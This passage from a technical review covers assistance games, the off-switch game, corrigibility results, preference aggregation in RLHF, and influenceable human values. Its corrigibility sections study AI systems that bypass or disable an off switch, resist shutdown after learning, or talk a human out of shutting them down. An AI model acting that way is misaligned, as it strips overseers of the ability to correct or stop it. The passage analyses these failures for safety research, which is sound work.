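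An assistant can also help without inferring θ. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to maximise the user's ability to bring about the changes she wants. This objective resembles the option-counting objectives proposed for compassion. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions than the alternative, and participants accepted a larger share of them.

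### How much of the best joint reward can a pair learn to earn?

None of these experiments guarantees that two players who start without a convention will find a good one. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, prove such a guarantee for a repeated version of the game. In each of T rounds, H sees that round's θ and acts, R sees her action and responds, and both see the reward. They measure success by assistance regret:

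α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (total reward the players earned)

Their algorithms make this regret small compared with T when α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. If the best pair would have averaged 0.9 per round, the players' long-run average is at least about 0.57. Total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code for H to signal policy changes through her actions, total regret grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

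The figure of 0.63 comes from a coverage problem. Suppose H's actions are buttons that do nothing except tell R something, and each of R's possible responses suits some values of θ and not others. With ten buttons, the players have to choose ten responses that together suit as many values of θ as possible. A response adds less the later it is chosen, because the earlier ones already suit some of the same values. In problems like this, fast algorithms can always achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, of the best possible coverage. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in assistance games unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems thought to have none. This limit applies to the worst case, and H and R may do much better in an ordinary game.

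The guarantee covers a narrower situation than the one in H's flat. H has to follow a specified learning algorithm, which people don't do. R also sees the reward after every round, whereas in the 2016 game its policy depends only on states and actions. Engineers usually lack a dependable measure of how well things went for H.

### What the definition takes as given

Assistance games replace a written objective with a written model of H, and that model can also be wrong. R's posterior is correct only if R knows how H's actions depend on θ. Milli and Dragan warn that specifying the human may be as hard as specifying the objective.

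The prior must also give some probability to H's true reward function, as in inverse reward design. Suppose that H has room for only 20 office supplies. No θ between 0 and 1 can express this limit, because every such θ gives an additional paperclip or staple a value of zero or more. Even if R could stop at 20, it would have no reason to, and watching H would only make it more confident in a wrong θ. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that such errors can remove R's incentive to obey a shutdown instruction.

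The definition also assumes that there is one H, that she has a θ and knows it, and that it never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a possible extension to games with several people whose objectives compete. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed in advance. They prove that if θ can depend on what the players do, then in some games no algorithm can learn to match the best pair.

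R's uncertainty makes it careful only while it can still learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once H has stopped acting, R's best policy is to maximise reward for the average θ, the same rule that led R through the lava in inverse reward design. While H can still react, R may do better to wait and see what she does.

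## Does uncertainty about the objective make a system accept correction?

H can respond to R's plans by switching R off. A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask whether uncertainty about H's objective is enough to make R corrigible, without a separate rule.

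### The value of waiting

The game is a very small assistance game. R has one possible act, worth U to H. R moves first and can act at once, bypassing the switch, switch itself off, or tell H its plan and wait. If it waits, H either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0.

Suppose R believes that the act is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while H knows which is true and always chooses correctly:

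| R's choice | If the act is worth +10 | If the act is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for H | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The value of waiting, Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the probability that H lets R go ahead when the act is worth U. For an H who never errs, π is 1 for good acts and 0 for bad ones, and the formula reduces to the smaller of two losses:

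Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

The first is what R would lose by switching itself off when the act was good (8), and the second is what it would lose by acting when the act was bad (4), so Δ is 4. Neither loss can be negative, which proves the main theorem, that R never does worse by waiting for a rational H. Waiting is strictly better if R gives the act some chance of being good and some chance of being bad, however small either chance is.

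The proof depends on the link between H's choice and U. If lightning cut R's power half the time, regardless of what R was doing, leaving the switch connected would be worth only 2, and R would do better to disconnect it. R also has no incentive to leave the switch connected if it is sure of U, because waiting for a rational H is then no better than choosing for itself, and waiting for an H who might err is worse.

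### Mistakes by the person

Now let H make the wrong choice at a rate e. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This falls below 4 once e exceeds one third, and R then acts without asking. That isn't always a fault. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

They also study an H who follows the noisy-choice model, and so errs less when more is at stake. If R's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value of waiting is

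Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(H overrules R)

The slope π′ measures how much more likely H is to allow an act as the act gets better. The first term is what R gains because H's decision depends on how good the act is, and the second is what R would lose if H overruled it at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal distributions and this pattern of errors are often unnatural assumptions. They allow R any belief and H any errors. With only two options, every kind of irrationality comes down to some probability of picking the wrong one, so R needs just two error rates: e₊ for stopping a good act and e₋ for allowing a bad one. In the example, R acts without asking if

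8e₊ > 4(1 − e₋)

The left side is the value lost when H stops good acts by mistake, and the right side is the harm she would prevent. Suppose she stops every bad act but also 60 per cent of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 3.2, so R bypasses her even though she would have prevented all the harm.

Benavoli and colleagues criticise this model for representing an H who errs as someone trying to minimise her own utility. That is an odd description of a person, but it does not change the calculations when she has only two options. Their more serious criticism is that the model takes R's beliefs as given, and so leaves out how R learns what H wants.

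A designer could try to make R defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this increased R's incentive to wait but reduced the average value it produced for its users. The loss was larger when R had more actions to choose from, because greater uncertainty about H's wishes also makes R worse at choosing which action to propose.

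### A wrong reward model

The theorem also assumes that R's probabilities are correct. Carey gives an example in which they are not. R can take a safe act worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky act is worth either 2 or −50. H knows θ and advises R. But in one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, and R calculates the value of the risky act as 2 + 52θ.

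The faulty R believes the risky act is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing H tells it about θ can change its choice. In 5 per cent of cases, R has the faulty function and θ is 1, so the result is −50. These cases alone lower the average by 2.5, and no case is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever H does. An off switch that R can ignore doesn't help, because R expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping.

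R is uncertain about H's objective throughout this example, but not about the part that is wrong. Engineers could try to widen its uncertainty to include such errors, but Carey answers that R would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that nobody can compute exactly with such a prior. Engineers would have to approximate it, and the approximation could contain its own mistakes. An off switch is meant for cases in which the other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on one of them working.

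### Repeated choices and costly questions

The off-switch game has only one round and no penalty for asking the human. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) change these assumptions and then try to restore corrigibility.

Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible acts. R proposes the first, and H tells it to shut down. R concludes that the first act is worse than being off, but the second might be good and 99 rounds remain. So R does nothing for the rest of the round, stays on and proposes the second act. Giving H a third answer, "wait", fixes this by letting her reject the act without asking R to shut down. If she chooses shutdown when she could have said "wait", R can infer that none of its acts is worth staying on for.

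With many rounds, R may also propose long plans, which people judge less reliably than single acts. H then errs more often, which gives R more reason to overrule her. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her only about small steps, but a robot that asks before it picks up each mug would be so annoying that it would be useless. One reader commented that small steps are not always easy to judge either, since nobody asked to approve single bits sent over the internet could tell what their effects would be.

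If each question reduces H's payoff by c, R asks only when the value of waiting exceeds c. In the running example with an H who never errs, that value is 4. Once R assigns a 99 per cent probability to the act being good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. The value of waiting is then only 0.2, and R stops asking if c is larger than that. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a person who wants to keep her supervisory role should not penalise R for sending messages.

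Freedman and Gleave point out that an R that skips a question may still shut down when told to. In most of the failures they describe, R paused or looked for more information instead of doing what H had just rejected. They therefore suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, though they have no bound on how much harm a nearly corrigible system could do.

### After R has learned all it can

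In the off-switch game, R can learn about U only by leaving the switch in H's hands. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that R might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself if it had another source of information. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky develops this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*.

Suppose R considers three very different goals that H might have. It believes that H knows which is right and would pursue it fairly well if R were off. R's options might then have these values:

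| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act now on the average of the three goals | 5 |
| Let H switch it off and pursue the right goal herself | 8 |
| Stay on, learn the right goal by watching H, then pursue it | 10 |

If R had only the first two options, it would readily accept being switched off. The third gives it a reason to resist, and a capable R can foresee this before it has learned anything. If R could achieve only 7 with the right goal, it would still defer to H, so the problem gets worse as R becomes more capable.

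Yudkowsky considers several ways out. Designers could make R believe that it cannot learn the goal by watching H. But R accepts shutdown only because it believes that H's actions depend on the right goal, which means it can learn about the goal by watching her. Designers could instead make R believe that H's actions are good under every remaining candidate goal, and so don't distinguish between them. A more capable R could then probably find something even better under all of them. If R decides that no evidence will settle which goal is right, it maximises the average of the candidates, just as it would if that average were its fixed objective.

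This does no harm if R has learned what H really wants, but R can finish learning and still be wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. It can learn the colour by watching people, but it can't learn that they don't want the paperclips.

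A comment on Freedman and Gleave's post attributes the problem to a wrong prior or a wrong model of how H's actions depend on her values. R can learn from an irrational H if it knows exactly how she is irrational. On this view, fully updated deference is a delayed form of Carey's problem. R's uncertainty may hide the error in its model while it is still learning, but once it has finished, it has no reason within the model to listen to H.

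R can also stay wrong even when its prior includes the right goal, because a literal R can run into the inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fisac describe. If the right goal and a rival have exactly the same best actions, and H picks evenly among them, R can't tell from her choice which of the two goals is right.

Yudkowsky thinks a solution would need R to expect its own conclusions to be wrong even after it has considered all the evidence, including H's desire to stop it. He compares this to a puzzle in decision theory in which a reliable predictor tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. He knows of no formal proposal for building such an R.

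### When R and H know different things

So far, H has known everything relevant about R's act. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each player private information. In their example, H wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and R doesn't. R knows whether the code for the job is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and H doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

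| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | 5 |

If R always waits, H's best reply is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. R and H do better if R runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. H replies as before, and the average is (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies has as high an average. Under the best policies, then, R sometimes acts without asking H, even though she makes no mistakes and asking her carries no penalty.

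In two extreme cases the answer is simple. If R knows nothing relevant that H doesn't also know, it can always wait without loss. If H knows nothing relevant that R doesn't, R never needs to wait. It would be natural to expect that telling H more always moves the game towards the first case, but Garber and colleagues prove that it can do the opposite. In a second example there are three versions and two types of code, again with all combinations equally likely:

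| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If H sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for R always to wait and for H to allow the code only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If she sees the whole number, the best plan is for R to run type A without asking and wait only with type B, which H then allows on 1.1 and 2.0. The average rises to 4/3, while always waiting would give 7/6. Better information lets H avoid the crash without losing the gain on 1.1, but only if she can tell that the code is type B. She can infer this from R's waiting only if R doesn't wait with type A.

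Giving R less information can also make it wait less. If R can tell H everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again. But if R can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

Garber and colleagues argue that R's failure to wait may be a problem even though these policies earn H the highest possible payoff. The payoff function may not capture everything H wants, so she may have reason to value control that it doesn't count. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

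### Deference as a separate requirement

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that uncertainty is necessary for safety but not sufficient. In their model, if R keeps only a single best estimate of H's utility and H sometimes errs, R never defers to H. They confirmed this in 1,000 simulated games in which R learned from 30 noisy choices.

Their second requirement is that R allow for incomplete preferences. A person who has to rank options she cannot compare looks unreliable, so an R without uncertainty will bypass her even if she is perfectly reasonable. The remedy is to let her say that she can't choose, and to have R keep a separate utility for each thing she cares about. Benavoli and colleagues prove that no alternative is then better on all of those utilities than deferring to a rational H. This is weaker than the original theorem because the same may be true of acting at once,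 so something else has to make R choose to defer.

The third requirement is non-Archimedean utility, which gives a shutdown order strict priority over R's tasks. Benavoli and colleagues use two ranked scores, the first for obedience and the second for the task, because adding a bonus for obedience to a single score doesn't work. Any finite bonus can be outweighed if R has enough tasks left. For example, if the bonus is 12 and each completed task is worth 5, R obeys with two tasks left, but with three it gains more by ignoring the order. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans worth the same, so R couldn't choose between good and bad ways of doing its job.

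The first score has to depend on H's orders, since she wants R off if she has ordered a shutdown and on otherwise. If R learns this score from records of her preferences that omit her orders, R will learn whichever preference was more common, and may then block every shutdown or shut itself down unasked. Benavoli and colleagues suggest building the first score into R and having R learn only the second.

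This makes deference a requirement of its own instead of a consequence of R's objective of serving H. Carey examines simpler versions. If engineers hard-code R to obey the switch in the sign-error game, H can order the safe act and shut R down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But if R can avoid the situation in which H can use the switch, a faulty R will do so. Designers could give R a large reward for shutting down, but then even a correctly programmed R shuts itself down and achieves nothing. They could instead give R exactly the reward it would have earned by carrying on, an approach known as utility indifference. R then leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would reduce its reward at all, but avoids it for the slightest gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

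Giving obedience strict priority leaves a similar gap. The model of Benavoli and colleagues assumes that the human, H, has already decided whether to give the order. If the robot, R, could influence that decision, it would score the same on obedience whether or not she gave the order, so the value of its tasks would give it a reason to talk her out of shutting it down. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled behaviour over time, when an agent might accept a loss now to control the button later, and that how to build such a system is still an open question.

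A separate requirement that R wait can also make H worse off. In the running example with an error rate of 0.4, waiting is worth 3.2 and acting 4, so forcing R to wait lowers H's expected payoff by 0.8 if R's beliefs are right. If the true probability of harm is instead 0.5, acting is worth −5 and waiting −1, so the requirement raises her expected payoff by 4. H therefore benefits from the requirement if she thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that R is wrong in this way. If R gave its own error the same probability, it would wait without being forced to. The requirement therefore matters when H has doubts about R that R does not share, and R's own uncertainty cannot protect her in those cases.

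## Whose values enter the objective, and how are they combined?

So far, R has served one person. When R's actions affect several people, its objective also depends on which people we include and what rule we use to combine their preferences.

Suppose vacuuming at ten in the evening is worth 3 to H, 2 to her flatmate and −6 to the neighbour downstairs. R vacuums if it adds up the values for the flat alone, which total 5, but waits if it includes the neighbour, which brings the total to −1. No rule for combining preferences can make up for leaving the neighbour out. LaCroix treats this as a separate source of misalignment. A system can perform almost perfectly and be open to inspection, yet still serve its developers in ways that harm the people it affects. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model.

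### Harsanyi's sum and Arrow's impossibility

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for adding utilities up. It has three conditions. Each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so each person i has a utility function uᵢ. The group's preferences, which R is to follow, satisfy the axioms too, so they have a utility function W. And if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. It follows that

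W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

for some fixed weights a₁, a₂ and so on. The last condition means that W depends only on the list of people's utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages everyone's utility, and it also averages W. A function that turns averages into averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums.

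The mother who would rather toss a coin for the concert ticket than give it to either child rejects the second condition, because her preference violates independence. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses another objection, that the utilities come from choices between gambles and may not measure well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) defend a utilitarian reading by starting with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assuming that it extends to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Even if both objections fail, the theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility gets.

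Kenneth Arrow's theorem starts from less information. Each person ranks at least three options, without saying how strongly she prefers one to another. The options could be almost anything: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* lists policies, election candidates and distributions of income. Arrow looked for a rule that turns people's rankings into one complete, transitive ranking for the group and meets four conditions:

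| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have |
| Pareto | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two |
| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences always become the group's |

He proved that no such rule exists. Majority voting, for instance, meets all four conditions but can produce a circular ranking. If three people's rankings of the flats match the earlier rankings by quiet, light and rent, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

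The two theorems are compatible because Harsanyi's sum uses the strength of people's preferences, which Arrow's rules may not use. Arrow excluded strength deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes his view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that the impossibility remains even if the rule can use each person's full utility function but cannot compare utilities between people. If R adds utilities to avoid Arrow's result, it therefore needs a way to compare them between people.

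### Comparing Ann's gain with Ben's

Ann gains 1 if R does X, and Ben gains 0.6 if R does Y instead. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 2 describes exactly the same preferences, but it can change what R does:

| Scale | Ann's gain from X | Ben's gain from Y | Larger sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 | 0.6 | X |
| Ben's utilities doubled | 1 | 1.2 | Y |
| Each person's worst option set to 0 and best to 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie |

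Despite looking neutral, the rule in the last row gives someone choosing between tea and coffee as much weight as someone choosing between pain and relief. Its result also depends on which options are listed. Adding an option Z worth 4 to Ann and 0 to Ben shrinks Ann's gain from X to 0.25, so Y beats X, even if Z later turns out to be impossible.

Multiplying utilities instead of adding them removes the problem of scale. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an option worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. With one person in each half, both sums are 4, but the products are 4 and 3, so the equal option wins. Doubling the second person's utilities changes the products to 8 and 6, and the equal option still wins. Adding 10 to her original utilities instead changes the products to 24 and 33, so the unequal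 option wins, even though her preferences are the same. R no longer needs the size of each person's unit, but it does need each person's zero point.

R can't learn how to scale different people's preferences by watching their choices, because it can't tell whether someone chooses consistently out of strong preference or just makes few mistakes. If R assumes the same β for Ann and Ben, and Ben makes fewer mistakes, it will wrongly infer that his preferences are stronger. Someone has to decide how to compare people's preferences and write that decision into the specification.

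### Voting without knowing it

Developers of language models often make this decision without stating it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, many people choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit one reward function to the pooled choices using the noisy-choice model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another response drawn at random.

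Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case of unlimited data and a separate score r(y) for each response y. At the best fit,

Borda count of y = average over responses z of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y)))

The right side rises with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda count must also have the higher reward.

Suppose 60 per cent of people gain 1 from response A and nothing from B, while 40 per cent gain 10 from B and nothing from A. The average gain is 0.6 from A and 4 from B. If people always choose what they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of comparisons and gets the higher reward. If they make mistakes with β = 1, A wins only 44 per cent, because people with little at stake make them more often. Noise can therefore reveal how much people care. In this example, B wins if β is below about 1.6.

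Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms those who need the grant. They note that giving more weight to extreme preferences could also be dangerous. They prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking of responses by average utility from comparisons pooled across people, even with unlimited data. They also identify a case in which pooled comparisons do give this ranking, which is when people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response.

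The Borda count also violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and developers add C, a clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats B and C 60 per cent of the time each, an average of 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, an average of 70 per cent, so B now wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but someone then has to define how close two answers are.

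Real reward models can't give every response a separate score, since they must also evaluate responses nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward computed from a few features can rank one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, weighting the comparisons suitably can prevent this.

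Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each response, to show where raters disagree. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25.1 per cent of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. A model that learned ranges and scored each response near the bottom of its range did so for 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

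### How much can comparisons lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest average utility R could have achieved divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a common scale, so their results already include a comparison between people. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

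(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) ÷ (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. An example based on their proof shows why. A fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. With β = 5, the special answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons, and the other answers tie with one another. The special answer is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08, but nothing in the comparisons shows which answer is special.

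For large β, the Borda count's distortion is at least about β, twice the unavoidable amount. The same result applies to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a similar formula to users' votes.

RLHF also penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, and Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, most comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward function fits those comparisons well but ranks the other two answers in the wrong order, and the model can realistically choose only between those two.

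Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the original model's own answers, rather than from disagreement between users. When the two are distributed alike, the distortion of a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards grows only in proportion to β, as it does for the best possible method. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by choosing carefully which answers people compare, but no method can avoid distortion that grows in proportion to β.

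Nash learning from human feedback reaches that limit exactly. It replaces the single reward function with a search for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in more than half of comparisons. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, the method gives each answer a third of the time. But if one answer beats every other, it always gives that one. When people choose reliably, it therefore picks A in the 60–40 example, as the Borda count does. Its guarantee covers the worst case, so it isn't necessarily better in every case.

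Collecting more than one comparison per person would help more, because a single comparison from each can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough, under mild conditions, to identify which kinds of people there are and how common each is. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) presents an approximate training method for data that pairs each comparison with another from the same user.

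A system can also give different people different answers. If half of users value only A and half only B, any fixed mix of answers satisfies half of them on average, but a system that knows each user's type can satisfy everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the Nash learning guarantee to many groups at once, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Giving each person a different answer works for coffee, but not when one person's answer affects someone else, as when H's noisy vacuum cleaner disturbs a neighbour.

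### Reasons to exaggerate

If people know how R combines their preferences, they may try to influence the result. Suppose five people share a house, and R again uses the Borda count, giving each person's first choice 2 points and second choice 1. Three people rank cleaning first, cooking second and gardening last. The other two prefer cooking, then cleaning, then gardening. Cleaning wins by 8 points to 7. But if those two say they like cleaning least, cooking wins by 7 points to 6.

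The same incentive appears in an assistance game with several people. In the one-person game, H and R receive the same reward, so H has no reason to mislead R. Suppose instead that Ann and Ben each have a private θ, and R maximises the sum of their rewards. Ben receives only his own part of that sum. If he can make his gain of 0.6 from Y look like 1.2, R does Y instead of X because it estimates that Y gives the higher total. Ben gains 0.6 and Ann loses 1.

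Lying takes more effort when R learns from people's actions instead of their words. Suppose Ben can only look keener on Y by doing extra work towards it himself. Pretending then leaves him better off only if the burden of that work is less than the 0.6 he gains. But if R becomes capable enough to make both X and Y ten times as valuable, Ben stands to gain 6, while the extra work may be no more of a burden than before. Watching what people do is therefore a weaker safeguard when R can do far more for them than they can do for themselves.

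In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a voting rule accepts any rankings, leaves nothing to chance and can produce at least three outcomes, it either sometimes rewards misreporting or lets one person dictate every outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues study two ways to avoid this. The first is to hold a separate vote on each choice between two actions. In their model, voters can't gain by misreporting in these votes, because a person's welfare is a sum over separate choices and votes record only which action she prefers. The second is to pick one person at random and do what that person wants.

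Both rules prevent exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, but this can lower the average gain. In the 60–40 example, majority voting chooses A, for an average gain of 0.6. Following a random person's choice gives an expected average gain of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.96, while choosing B would give 4. A rule that used the size of people's gains could choose B, but it would give people a reason to overstate their gains.

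Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. Suppose late vacuuming is worth 5 to H, 3 to her flatmate and −6 to the neighbour. The total is positive, so R would vacuum, but a limit of 4 on anyone's loss would prevent this. The limit protects the neighbour even when others outvote him or gain more in total than he loses. But it also lets him block anything by claiming a loss of more than 4, so the limit works only if R has independent evidence of how much he minds.

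### Leaving some comparisons open

Honest reports on a common scale would still not settle every question. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, considers decisions that affect how many people exist, and draws on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The table illustrates one of them, with welfare on a scale where any life above 0 is worth living:

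| Population | Compared with the row above | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 90 | – | – |
| The same 10 at 91, plus 1,000 others at 1 | No worse | The first 10 gain, and the added lives are worth living |
| 1,010 people at 2 | At least as good | Everyone is equal, and all but 10 are better off |
| 1,010 people at 3 | Better | Everyone is better off |

The last population is therefore better than the first. But many people believe that a small, very happy population can be at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. No complete ranking can satisfy all four principles. Eckersley argues that learning an objective from people doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving feedback hold the same conflicting principles.

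Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. Their objectives should either leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or attach a degree of confidence to each ranking, such as a 70 per cent chance that one outcome is better. Leaving a single comparison open isn't enough, because if R is uncertain only between the first population and the last, the three steps in the table still imply that the last is better. Eckersley proves that at least two of the principles must become uncertain.

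One objection is that few systems decide who will exist. Eckersley replies that software for allocating doctors' time or medical tests already trades length of life against quality of life and fertility. Some philosophers respond to the theorems by giving up one of the principles and accepting that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be best. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build that answer into a system while people disagree about it so widely.

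As with one person's incomplete preferences, a harder problem is that R still has to act when its objective doesn't rank the options. Eckersley considers several ways to choose and finds none of them ideal. Assigning a probability to each candidate objective doesn't remove the difficulty. If R maximises the probability-weighted average score, it has a complete ranking again and must violate one of the principles. If it always picks the option more likely to be better, its preferences can form a cycle, as majority votes can.

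Even so, a partial ranking can settle many cases. Suppose H can't say exactly how Ben's utilities compare with Ann's, but is sure that one unit of his is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 of hers. Ben's gain from Y is then worth at most 0.9 of Ann's units, less than the 1 she gains from X, so R can do X without knowing more. If the upper limit is 2, Ben's gain could be worth as much as 1.2, and R has to leave the choice to someone else.

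## Which values count when people change their minds?

One person's preferences can conflict over time, much as two people's can. At 30, H may want R to keep her evenings free for work, and at 60 she may wish it hadn't. Assistance games avoid this problem by fixing θ before the first move. This assumes that people's preferences don't change, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research that contradicts it. For example, hunger makes people less patient. After choosing between two things, people often come to like the chosen one more and the other less. As they age, they tend to care more about meaningful relationships.

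Conflicts between H's earlier and later values also differ from conflicts between people, because R can influence which values H ends up with. Kanwal and Tran cite a Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in which changing what users saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. If R assumes that θ is fixed, it will mistake values it helped create for values H already had. For example, if it introduces H to gambling and she then gambles every night, it will conclude that she wanted to gamble all along.

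### Rewards that R can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. Their dynamic reward MDP has a whole family of reward functions, one for each θ, and θ changes along with the state of the world:

P(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

Here θ covers anything that affects how H evaluates what happens, including her beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ she could come to have. R can treat θ as part of the state and learn to predict how it changes, but this doesn't settle which θ should be used to score R's actions.

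Suppose H spends her evenings reading, and rates each one 5. R could push her into a new pastime instead. Her present values rate an evening of it at −3, but the first evening changes her values, and her new values rate it at 10. Three scoring rules give these totals:

| Whose values score each evening | Two evenings: leave her alone / influence her | Three evenings: leave her alone / influence her |
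|---|---|---|
| H's at the start | 10 / −6 | 15 / −9 |
| H's at the end | 10 / 20 | 15 / 30 |
| H's at that moment | 10 / 7 | 15 / 17 |

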